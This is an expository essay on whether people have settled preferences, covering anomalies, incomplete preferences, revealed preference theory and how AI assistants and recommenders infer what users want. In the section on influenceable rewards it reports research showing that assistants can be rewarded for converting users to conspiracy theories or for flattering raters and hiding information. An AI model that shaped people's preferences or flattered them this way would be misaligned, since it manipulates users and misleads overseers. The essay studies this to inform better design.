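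Answers can also converge because people copy prices. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?*, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call this shaping. In many earlier auctions, the second-highest bid set the price for buyers and the second-lowest asking price set it for sellers. Buyers therefore saw a price above most of their bids, and sellers saw one below most of their asking prices. If both groups moved towards the price they saw, the gap between bids and asking prices would close without anyone having learned what they wanted. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler instead set the price at the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price in ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. Buyers then lowered their bids and sellers raised their asking prices, which is hard to explain as people discovering what a mug is worth to them.

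Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies—and creates new ones*, found little sign of copying. Their participants lowered their bids after bad outcomes. A moderate amount of market experience eliminated the usual preference reversal, but with more experience the opposite reversal appeared. This may have happened because the $ bet usually loses, and repeated losses lowered its price below that of the P bet. Loomes and colleagues didn't play out any bets until the end, which may be why reversals persisted in their auctions. Whatever the explanation, if participants were discovering a settled preference, their bids should have stopped changing when they reached it rather than continuing to the opposite reversal.

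An experimenter can get rid of reversals faster by exploiting them. Chu and Chu put participants who gave inconsistent answers through cycles of losing trades, much like the stamp collector's, and the participants soon learned to avoid these losses, even with new bets. But people can learn to give consistent answers without finding out what they want. Ariely and colleagues' participants also answered consistently, but they based their answers on an arbitrary starting point.

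Humphrey, Lindsay and Starmer (2012) found that experience of choosing made people more willing to trade away something they had been given, while experience of consuming the goods had no effect. If people discover their tastes, we might expect consuming a good to help more than trading it. The evidence for discovery is fairly good for the gap between buying and selling prices, but it doesn't extend to anomalies in general.

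### The inner rational agent

Economists who want to advise people despite these anomalies often try to correct for them. They ask what a person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly and treat the answer as her real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this assumes a rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its wishes before they become choices. They think psychology gives us no reason to believe in such an agent.

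A diner might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. She knows how both taste and how they affect her health, and she isn't confused either time. To call one of these choices a mistake, an economist needs to know what she wants regardless of the display. If the display partly determines what she wants, correcting her reasoning won't reveal a settled preference.

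This objection also applies to the noise models. Fitting a Mallows model to the diner's choices will always produce some central ranking. If the cake was at the front on three-quarters of the recorded days, the model will put cake first and treat the fruit days as errors. A different mix of displays would produce a different "true" ranking.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman identified and questioned three complaints in the critique: that psychology provides no basis for purified preferences, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make choosing easier instead of satisfying purified preferences. Defenders of purification, including Hausman, generally deny that it requires an inner agent. We can ask what someone would prefer if she didn't make certain errors without supposing that part of her already prefers it, much as we can ask how fast she would run without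 a limp. In *On the Econ within*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which is reasoning well, from structural rationality, which is having attitudes that fit together. If a purified preference is only what a person would prefer once her preferences fitted together, nobody has to imagine a perfect reasoner inside her. This reply seems right, but it may not help the diner, because she could be coherent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit.

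The critique is weakest when something outside the person determines which option is better. If Alice only wants to get to work quickly, the fastest route is best for her regardless of her psychology. The critique is much stronger for music, furniture or a holiday, where her own response is the only standard.

### When the offer shapes the preference

Suppose a music service plays someone jazz every evening until she loves it, and its designers then cite her enjoyment as proof that jazz was the right recommendation. If the service had played her folk instead, the designers might now be citing her love of folk. When a recommendation helps to form a preference, satisfying that preference can't justify the recommendation.

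Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a formal model of this problem. In the usual model of a learning system, a single reward function R assigns a value to each action in each situation. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. After each action a in situation s, the world and the person both change, with probability

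P(next s, next θ | s, θ, a)

The assistant's actions therefore affect how she will judge its later ones. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every θ she could end up in.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. At first, he rates being shown one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the assistant shows him one a day and adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after the first day, zero after the second, and positive from the third, so the policy that maximises the total is to convert him. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose and find a problem with each.

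| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It pays to convert Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | It pays to convert Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Her old preferences stay in force after she has good reason to change them |
| Natural shifts reward | The people she would have become without the assistant | The assistant can't help her improve on that path, and may still influence her badly |
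| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that her preferences develop as they would have without the assistant | Often the assistant can do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Clickbait wins, because its cost in trust comes later |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which version that is |
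| ParetoUD | Every version of her, each of which must do at least as well as without the assistant | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Initial reward can lead an assistant to keep encouraging a person in something they have come to hate. It looks safest because an assistant that ignores a person's future preferences seems to have no reason to change them, but Carroll and colleagues give a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will urge him to write. Once he is a poet he will hate it, but the assistant will keep urging him on because it still follows his original ambition.

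They argue that some current systems come close to optimising objectives in the table. A recommender that maximises clicks over time resembles real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. Chatbot training often resembles final reward, because annotators rate an answer after reading it. This gives the chatbot an incentive to win them over by flattering them or hiding information.

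We can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different story. For example, if Bob dreads his first piano lesson but loves the later ones, most people would want the assistant to sign him up.

Several of these objectives compare the assistant with one that does nothing, but a curator may not have that option. A service with 10,000 films has to show some of them first, and even alphabetical order favours some films. The model also assumes that a person in a given state has definite evaluations. Someone who constructs her preference while answering may have had none before the assistant asked, so "the person at the start" may have no preference for the designer to use.

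Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* accepts that assistants will influence people's preferences and tries to limit how they do so. The assistant should improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, subject to five constraints. It should keep her options open when its estimates are uncertain, avoid setting her momentary wants against her goals and values, avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate, limit how far it shifts her preferences, and leave her with a history she endorses when she looks back.

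The limit on influence compares her expected preferences under the assistant's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

sum over t of d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]) ≤ B

Here d is the distance between the two at time t, and B is the total influence allowed. A separate cap, δ, limits the distance at any one time. Kanwal and Tran intend this cap to limit how fast preferences shift, but as written it limits how far preferences can be from the baseline. It would therefore allow a sudden shift smaller than δ but rule out a slow drift beyond δ.

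The endorsement constraint has the same weakness as final reward, since the converted Bob would look back on the change with approval. The constraint on factual beliefs would probably protect him, because conspiracy theories are mostly false. It wouldn't protect the jazz listener, who has acquired a taste rather than a false belief. Only the limit on influence could do much to protect her, and Kanwal and Tran leave others to choose B, δ, the distance measure and the baseline. The baseline can be something other than doing nothing, and for teaching they suggest a human tutor. That is more practical than ParetoUD, but whoever chooses the tutor also decides which changes count as ordinary education.

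### What would count as evidence

One test of whether people have settled preferences is whether their choices converge with experience. A music service could give similar listeners different first recommendations at random, then let them explore freely without seeing what other people chose. The groups should end up with much the same mix of music if their tastes were settled beforehand, and with different mixes if the first recommendations formed their tastes.

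Ariely and colleagues came close to this test when they auctioned the unpleasant noises to groups of six to eight people. Bids converged within each group, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups stayed apart. Participants earned an average of 8 cents per sound in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. The experiment lasted only 25 minutes, and months of listening might produce a different result. The random start is essential because a single listener's choices will grow steadier whether she is discovering a taste or acquiring one.

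Agreement across ways of asking would also be evidence of a settled ranking. If a person has one, choosing, pricing and rating should all reveal it, and any mismatches should be random rather than predictable from the form of the question. People's answers about the two bets fail this test badly. A film service could run the test by asking users both to rate films and to choose between pairs of them. If both methods give the same order, the service has some reason to treat that order as the user's own. But if they differ in a consistent direction, collecting more ratings will only make the service more certain of how the user rates films, not of whether she has a settled ranking.

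## What if a person has no preference between two options?

A traveller who hesitates between a cheap, cramped flight and a more expensive, roomier one may be indifferent, may have a preference she hasn't worked out yet, or may have no ranking of the two. Philosophers call options without a ranking incommensurable or incomparable, but they disagree about how the two terms differ, so "unranked" is safer.

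She might shrug in all of these cases, but each calls for different help. If she is indifferent, an assistant can book either flight, and a one-dollar discount on one should be enough to decide between them. If she has a preference she hasn't yet worked out, more facts may help her find it. If the flights are unranked, a small discount won't decide between them, and she may already have all the facts.

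### The small-improvement test

One can test whether two options are equally good by slightly improving one and asking the person to compare them again. If they were exactly equal, the improved option must now be better than the other. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, applies this test to a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. An extra $1,000 in salary makes the legal career better than it was but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one, so the two careers were not equally good to begin with.

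The improvement has to be big enough to notice. The drinker who can't taste one grain of sugar would also fail to prefer an improved cup, because she can't detect the improvement. An assistant running the test should therefore first check that the person prefers the improved option to the original.

When a person has no preference between two careers, one may still be better without anybody being able to tell. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some philosophers think such ignorance explains every case in which two options seem neither better, worse nor equal. Chang's counterexample is a choice between coffee and tea. Someone who has tasted both may judge that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing. Jeff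 McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might have faded by the time she tried the tea, so Chang offers the example of two dresses hanging side by side instead.

These examples work because a person has authority over how things taste or look to her, but nobody has that authority over how thirty years in a career will turn out. For such cases, Chang describes a hiring committee that studies two candidates exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more philosophical talent. She argues that the committee has positive evidence for this conclusion, beyond its failure to find a winner. This argument is less convincing, because even a careful committee could have missed something.

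### Parity or vagueness

Chang thinks the careers may still be comparable through a fourth relation, besides better, worse and equally good, which she calls being on a par.

Chang's argument starts with Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative either. She then imagines a long line of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor named Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so they are comparable. Chang thinks such a small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Applying this to each step back up the line, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although none of the three usual relations holds between them.

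Chang's argument resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so a man with no hair isn't bald, but she denies that it has the same flaw. Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, thinks these cases are purely a matter of vagueness. He compares a reddish orange with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely aren't, and those in between are borderline. He thinks "better" has borderline cases of the same kind. His example is Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or try to join the Free French Forces in Britain.

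Broome once based his view on the principle that if X is definitely not better than Y, and it is not definitely false that Y is better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now accepts that the principle can fail. Luke Elson describes preferring to holiday in large countries, with no preference among large countries or among small ones. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, and it is unsettled whether France is better than Ireland. The principle would make France definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. Broome considers the example contrived and thinks the principle may still hold in ordinary cases.

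Broome also argues that the case for an option should strengthen gradually as the option improves. If the journey to Britain becomes safer in small steps, the case for leaving rather than staying should get stronger with each step. Vagueness explains this easily, because leaving is better than staying on more and more of the reasonable ways to make "better" precise. If there were a range of cases where leaving was definitely neither better than staying, nor worse, nor equally good, the case for leaving would seem not to strengthen within that range. Broome admits that this argument is inconclusive, since something other than vagueness could account for the gradual change.

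### Requiring every utility function to agree

A single utility function requires complete preferences. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory of utility without that requirement. In the form now common, a person has a set U of utility functions, and lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for her when

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U

where E is the average over the lottery's possible outcomes. If every function gives p and q the same value, she is indifferent. If some functions favour p and others favour q, the two are unranked.

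Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries fit this rule exactly when they meet four conditions. The preferences must be transitive, and every lottery must be at least as good as itself. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one must not change how they compare, and the preferences must not jump as probabilities change. These are the standard conditions for expected utility, without completeness and with a slightly stronger form of continuity.

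Suppose the traveller scores flights out of ten for price and comfort, with a higher price score for a cheaper ticket. She has no exact exchange rate between the two, but any weight w on price from 0.3 to 0.7 seems reasonable to her. Each weight gives one utility function:

u(flight) = w × price + (1 − w) × comfort

| Flight | Price, comfort | Value at w = 0.3 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.7 |
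|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 3 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| B | 5, 6 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| C | 4, 5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| A, improved | 8.2, 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

B beats C by one point at every weight. A beats B only when the weight w is above 0.5, so those two are unranked. The improved A beats the original at every weight but still loses to B when w is below about 0.47, which is the pattern the small-improvement test is meant to detect. A would have to gain more than 1.2 points on both scores to beat B at every weight.

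An assistant should therefore drop C and show A and B. It has to compare all three flights to do this, because C is at least as good as A at some weights, so comparing C with A alone wouldn't rule it out.

A fourth flight, D, scores 6 for price and 4 for comfort. It beats A when w is below a third and beats B when w is above two thirds, so it is unranked against both. Under a rule the encyclopedia calls maximisation, a choice is justified if no alternative is better, so D should stay. But at every weight either A or B beats D, so the traveller would never pick it if she settled on a weight, and a curator who wants a short menu could reasonably leave it out.

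The same arithmetic fits several views of what the range of weights means. If the traveller has one true weight but doesn't know it, the range from 0.3 to 0.7 represents her ignorance, and good questions should narrow it. An assistant could also average over the range, which would put the improved A slightly ahead of B. If she has no single weight, averaging would assign her an exchange rate she doesn't have. On Broome's view, each weight is one way to make "better" precise, and an option is definitely better only if it scores higher under every weight. Someone who believes the options are incomparable could use the same table, so the arithmetic doesn't show which view is right. On either view, the assistant has no grounds for telling her that one of the two flights is better.

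### Do people really leave options unranked?

A missing preference is hard to observe because experimenters usually infer preferences from choices, and people can choose an option without preferring it. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people wait until a later session to choose between a risky prospect and a sure amount. People did so even when waiting cost them a little, which the researchers took as a sign of true indecisiveness. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, object that this interpretation assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a wish for flexibility. Someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she thought she might feel differently next week.

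Cettolin and Riedl's experiment used two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. Participants picked a winning colour and could win €15 by drawing it. They knew the mix in one urn, which went from all red to all black over 21 rows, changing by five balls each time. They didn't know the mix in the other urn, which stayed the same throughout. In each row they could choose either urn or let a fair random device choose for them.

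The known urn gets steadily better or worse down the list, so a person with a single estimate of her chances with the unknown urn can be exactly indifferent in at most one row. But about half the participants used the random device in several rows. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because hardly anyone used the device in more than one row when a safe payment replaced the unknown urn.

Some participants may have liked randomising, as many of Agranov and Ortoleva's students seemed to, because a coin toss between known and unknown odds spreads the uncertainty. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), describes the result more cautiously. It reports that about half the participants violated at least one of two assumptions, completeness and certainty independence. Under certainty independence, mixing an uncertain bet with one of known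 value can't produce something better than both, so a participant who preferred the mixture could have violated only that assumption and still had complete preferences.

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) studied preferences without using coin tosses. More than 1,300 people compared gambles on a dictionary's word of the day, such as one paying $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. They could prefer either gamble, call them equally good, or skip the question if they couldn't rank them. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each person's preferences using only the questions that person answered. They then used the estimate to predict which gamble the person would choose in a question he or she hadn't seen, and paid out that gamble. This gave people a reason to answer when they knew what they wanted and to skip when they didn't.

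In the main sample, 39% of people skipped at least one comparison. This group skipped only about 7% of their comparisons, and the sample as a whole skipped about 3%. People took longest on the questions they skipped, which counts against the idea that they skipped to save effort. They also tended to skip gambles that were relatively "far apart", whereas someone with limited discernment should have the most trouble with options that are nearly the same.

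These gambles were about as simple as choices get. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the options more complex and ambiguous, 76% of people skipped at least once. The share could well be higher for choices between holidays or careers.

The experiment also suggests what kind of help would work. Someone who can't compare two insurance policies may not know how likely she is to fall ill or how much risk she is willing to take. Only the first problem calls for more information. Among people who were certain how likely the word was to be a verb, 36% skipped a comparison, compared with 43% of those who were uncertain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the exact probability, the share who skipped didn't fall. They conclude that the gaps in people's preferences come mainly from imprecise tastes, so better forecasts would have done little for these people.

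Other experiments found that hesitation follows some patterns. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let participants select several options from a menu, which helps to separate indifference from indecision. Three models of stable preferences with ties or gaps together explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from utility maximisation mainly by deferring, and less by making inconsistent choices. Transitive but incomplete preferences fitted most of them better than the standard model did.

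### What a forced choice records

Nielsen and Rigotti also gave the same people the same comparisons without the options to skip or declare a tie. People's choices then violated transitivity far more often, and the missing answers could explain about a third of the violations. In at least one comparison, 95% of people stated a strict preference for one gamble when they were free to skip but chose the other when forced to choose. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as gaps in people's preferences that they didn't report or weren't aware of.

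That 95% probably overstates how common the gaps are. Someone who answered 40 questions twice, with a 7% chance of reversing each answer by mistake, would reverse at least one about 95% of the time. Nielsen and Rigotti's better evidence is that people reversed most often on the questions that other people tended to skip. But a hard question could cause both mistakes and skipping, so this doesn't fully separate gaps from noise.

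Suppose the traveller comparing the two flights behaves like the person with two scales in Benavoli and colleagues' model, and picks a weight between 0.3 and 0.7 at random each time an interviewer makes her choose. She then takes A over B half the time. If she is asked only once and picks A, she appears to have a firm preference for A. Averaged over many answers, the two flights look equally good, and software that assumes a single scale would predict that a small discount would decide her choice.

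She chooses the interviewer's slightly improved version of A over B in 58% of choices, which the software would treat as a weak preference for the improved flight. She chooses it over the original A every time. If A and B were equal on one scale, with independent errors, she would choose the improved flight over each of them equally often.

Forced choices can also make her look irrational. She always chooses B over C, but she chooses A over B half the time and C over A one time in twelve. If she picks a new weight for each question, about one in 24 sets of three answers will form a cycle like the stamp collector's (A over B, B over C, and C over A), although no single weight produces one.

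This pattern rules out independent errors on one scale, but it doesn't prove that her preferences are incomplete. A person with a true weight of 0.5 who misremembered it each time would make the same choices. More forced choices wouldn't distinguish that person from someone with no true weight, so an interviewer would have to allow other answers. If she said "equally good", an assistant could choose for her, but if she said "I can't compare them", it should keep offering both flights and leave that comparison out of its estimate of her tastes. People may overuse the second answer if it saves them effort, so it is informative only if they have some reason to compare the options when they can.

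### Can someone trade her way to a worse option?

The main practical objection to incomplete preferences is that they seem to permit a series of swaps that leaves a person worse off. Suppose the traveller holds the improved A. She swaps it for B, which isn't worse, and then swaps B for the original A, which isn't worse than B. She now has a worse flight than her first at every weight. If she pays to get her first flight back, she has lost money and can repeat the same swaps.

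This is less damaging than the stamp collector's problem, because the collector wants to make each trade, whereas the traveller may make hers but could also decline them all. But an assistant programmed to accept any swap unless the new option is worse could lose a great deal this way.

According to the encyclopedia, Broome answers that an earlier choice commits a person to more than the option she took. If she chooses a career in law over one in music, she also chooses it over any worse career in music, and should refuse a worse one if it comes up later. Chang reaches a similar result by arguing that when two options are on a par, a person can create a reason to stick with one by committing herself to it.

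Broome's answer suggests that an assistant should never accept an option worse than one it has already given up. After swapping the improved A for B, the assistant would refuse the original A. Refusing doesn't leave the traveller worse off by her own standards, because the original A isn't better than B. The rule also can't make her miss a definite improvement. If some flight were better than B but worse than the improved A, then the improved A would have been better than B, and the assistant wouldn't have swapped it for B.

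Under the rule, a flight she can no longer have still affects what she does now. Two travellers with the same preferences, both holding B, could rightly treat the same offer differently because only one once held the improved A. Blocking the loss matters much more than avoiding what may seem odd about this.

Broome also allows people to change their minds. Someone who disowns her choice of law may take up the worse musical career without being irrational, even though she ends up worse off than she could have been. An assistant shouldn't disown a choice on her behalf, so it should ask her before making such a swap. It also needs a record of what she has given up, so an assistant that forgets each session when it ends couldn't follow the rule.

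## Do choices reveal what a person wants?

Most assistants have only a log of what people clicked, bought or watched, and their designers treat it as a record of what people want. Few assistants ask people which options they can't compare, or whether they want to take back an answer. Economists developed the theory behind inferring preferences from choices long before recommender systems existed, and they have argued about it ever since.

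### From shopping baskets to preferences

Paul Samuelson wanted a theory of consumer demand that didn't depend on utility, which nobody could measure. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he started from purchases alone. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the first. His main condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that she never reveals the opposite preference.

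Suppose coffee and cake cost £2 each, and she spends £20 on 7 coffees and 3 cakes. She could have had 4 coffees and 6 cakes for the same money. The next week coffee costs £1 and cake £3, and she spends £22 on 4 coffees and 6 cakes, although her earlier basket would have cost only £16. She has broken the axiom, and an economist can tell this from her receipts alone.

Similarly, if a person's choices from every possible menu drawn from a finite set of options obey the axiom, a single complete and transitive ranking explains them all. Economists call that ranking her preferences, but so far it only summarises what she picks.

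To conclude that the option a person picked is better for her, we have to assume that she was trying to benefit herself, knew what the options were, wasn't swayed by something irrelevant, such as their position on the page, and didn't slip when choosing. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that much of machine learning makes this inference while relaxing only the last assumption. Many papers on recommender systems, for example, assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding.

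### Motive, belief and framing

Amartya Sen's *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) questions the assumption about motive, using the example of two prisoners who would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does. If both stay silent because they think betrayal is wrong, they act just like people who want to stay silent for its own sake, so their behaviour doesn't show which motive they have.

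In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen separates sympathy from commitment. If you help someone because their suffering upsets you, that is sympathy, and helping makes you feel better too. Commitment means choosing something you believe will leave you worse off than another available option, because you think it is right. In one of Sen's examples, two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The second asks which one he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has no reason to complain, since that is the one he got. Politeness would have made the first boy choose the small apple, even though he wanted the large one.

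An economist can reply that the boy prefers being polite with a small apple to being rude with a large one. This keeps his choices consistent, but we can no longer infer from his preference which apple he would enjoy more, which is what someone buying apples for him needs to know.

Politeness can also break the weak axiom. In an example from Sen's later work, a guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. Adding an apple makes her choose something she had turned down. A curator who removes some options may also change which of the remaining ones people think it is acceptable to pick.

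Daniel Hausman's main objection, in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), is that choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so nobody can work out the preferences without assuming something about the beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice doesn't show that he prefers death to life with Juliet, because he doesn't think life with her is possible. Hausman still thinks choices can be good evidence of what benefits people, provided that they are pursuing their own good, know the relevant facts and judge them well. Those conditions are more likely to hold for someone buying her usual coffee than for someone choosing a pension.

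A person's choices can conflict across frames, which are features such as display order that affect a choice but seem irrelevant to how good it is. Bernheim and Rangel propose a cautious rule for using such choices in welfare economics in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Option x is unambiguously better than y if the person never picks y when x is also available, whatever else is on the menu and whatever the frame. They prove that this relation has no cycles, so every finite menu has at least one option that no other option on it unambiguously beats.

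The rule doesn't rank cake against fruit for the diner who takes whichever is at the front of the counter. But if she never takes a stale sandwich when either is available, the rule ranks both above the sandwich. A curator following the rule would show her the cake and the fruit, just as it would show the traveller both of her unranked flights.

Taken literally, though, the rule fails when choices are noisy. Alice picks her second-best route over the best one on one morning in ten, so under the rule the best route isn't unambiguously better for her. One slip in a thousand would have the same effect, and in the Mallows model every pair eventually becomes unranked. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if other evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options. That would help with Romeo, but Alice's log contains no such evidence. An analyst could replace "never" with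 "less than 20% of the time", but would have to justify that threshold.

### Two defences

In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Gul and Pesendorfer reply to the critics that economic models are about people's choices and not about what happens in the mind or brain, so psychological evidence about how people decide can't refute the models. They argue that when economists call one outcome better for a person, they mean that she would choose it, and that helping people to want better things is a therapist's job.

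They also deny that every odd choice calls for psychology. Their own earlier model of temptation uses nothing but choices, including choices between menus. It values a menu M at

W(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

where u is how good an option is for her without temptation, and v is how tempting it is. Let fruit have u = 4 and v = 0, and cake u = 1 and v = 2. A menu with only fruit is worth 4. If both are available, she still picks fruit, but the menu is worth only 4 − 2 = 2 because resisting the cake takes effort. If the cake's v were 5, she would pick it, and the menu would be worth 6 − 5 = 1. In both cases she would rather go to a café that doesn't sell cake. An observer who sees which café she chooses learns something that her orders at the counter don't show. This only works if she foresees the temptation and has another café to go to.

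Johanna Thoma's *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory* (2021) answers the objection about belief. Thoma concedes that economists need to know something about a person's mind, but only to describe the options as that person sees them. Preference itself can still be a matter of behaviour. As Romeo saw it, he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal a preference between those two.

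Both defences seem sound for someone who wants to predict demand. A supermarket manager can predict cake sales without knowing whether customers buy cake from weakness, from politeness or because they like it. But an assistant that picks options for a person's benefit is closer to Gul and Pesendorfer's therapist than to their economist. It has to check whether the person's choices rest on false beliefs, as Romeo's did when he thought Juliet was dead.

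### Why more data doesn't separate wants from mistakes

An engineer might hope to infer people's wants and their mistakes together, given enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails even with perfect data. They split a person into a reward function R, which says how good each action is for her in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her skill, habits and biases. If π is her complete behaviour, the observer looks for a pair that satisfies

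p(R) = π

Even if an observer knew what a person would do in every situation, any reward function would still fit her behaviour. This is because it can be paired with a planner, a rule for turning wants into actions, that produces her actual behaviour whatever she wants.

The Mallows model provides an exact example. The person from the first table has the true ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ and an accuracy parameter φ of 1. Suppose a second person has the reverse true ranking, x₃, x₂, x₁, and φ = −1, so that each pair she gets wrong makes a ranking more likely instead of less. With three items, a ranking that has d wrong pairs for the first person has 3 − d for the second, and each ranking has the same probability for both people. For example, both consult the ranking x₁, x₂, x₃ in 48.6% of draws. The first person usually gets what she wants, while the second usually gets what she least wants. An assistant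 should steer the first towards x₁ and the second towards x₃, but it cannot tell them apart from their choices, however many it observes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't choose between the two descriptions by preferring the simpler one, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. Most people would call the second description absurd and the first simpler, but Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning a sensible pair (p, R) into its opposite takes only two changes of sign, one on the planner and one on the reward, so the two programs are about equally long.

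Some useless descriptions are probably even shorter than the sensible one. A program could encode what the person does and add that she wants nothing. It could also describe her as perfectly rational and wanting exactly what she does, or as perfectly irrational and wanting to avoid everything she does. None of these descriptions has to account for her biases. A realistic one would have to specify, for example, how strongly an arbitrary number affects what she will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

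Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the useless descriptions are close to the shortest possible, as long as the programming language isn't designed to make them long. They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic descriptions are longer, citing the detail these need and the way judgements of rationality differ between cultures, between people and even within one person. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it, the sign change leaves an assistant unable to choose between a person's wants and their opposites.

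Every day, people work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that we didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. One is that φ is positive, which means that people get more pairs right than wrong. Asking people doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because an answer is also behaviour, and the assistant has to assume that the answer is sincere and well informed. But an assistant can start from assumptions that nobody seriously disputes, such as that commuters don't try to take the slowest road. The hard cases are those where sensible people disagree about whether a choice is a mistake.

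### Why a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a guest who eats a whole bowl of potato chips at a party. The host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl, but she may be hoping he will put it somewhere else. If she makes the same choice every time, a test of whether her choices are consistent would not show that they differ from what she wants.

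They build a model of a social media user on this idea. The user sees one item after another, and two systems decide whether she continues. An impulsive system reacts only to the current item. With probability p the item appeals to it, and she goes on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise a reflective system decides. After each item, the reflective system still wants more with probability q and has had enough with probability 1 − q. Until it has had enough, it gets an average value v from each item. Viewing any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing.

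A session therefore has two parts. The first lasts until the reflective system has had enough, which takes 1 / (1 − q) items on average. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive system keeps her there. The chance that this unwanted tail contains at least n items is pⁿ, and adding up p + p² + p³ and so on gives an average length of p / (1 − p). At p = 0.5 the tail averages one item, and at p = 0.9 it averages nine. Together,

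expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

The reflective system also decides whether to open the app at all, and it anticipates the tail. If the expected value of opening it is negative, she doesn't open the app.

The table shows the results for v = 2 and W = 1. In the first five rows, q is 0.8, so she wants five items on average.

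| q | p | Expected session length | Expected value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 items | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 items | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 (five sixths) | 10 items | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0, because she stays away | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 items | 10 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the fourth row from the last. She looks at ten items in both, but in one she would have been just as well off never opening the app, and in the other she has the best session in the table. If the platform keeps making its content harder to put down, engagement climbs steadily until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants only to make users happy, so the error comes from its limited data, not from greed.

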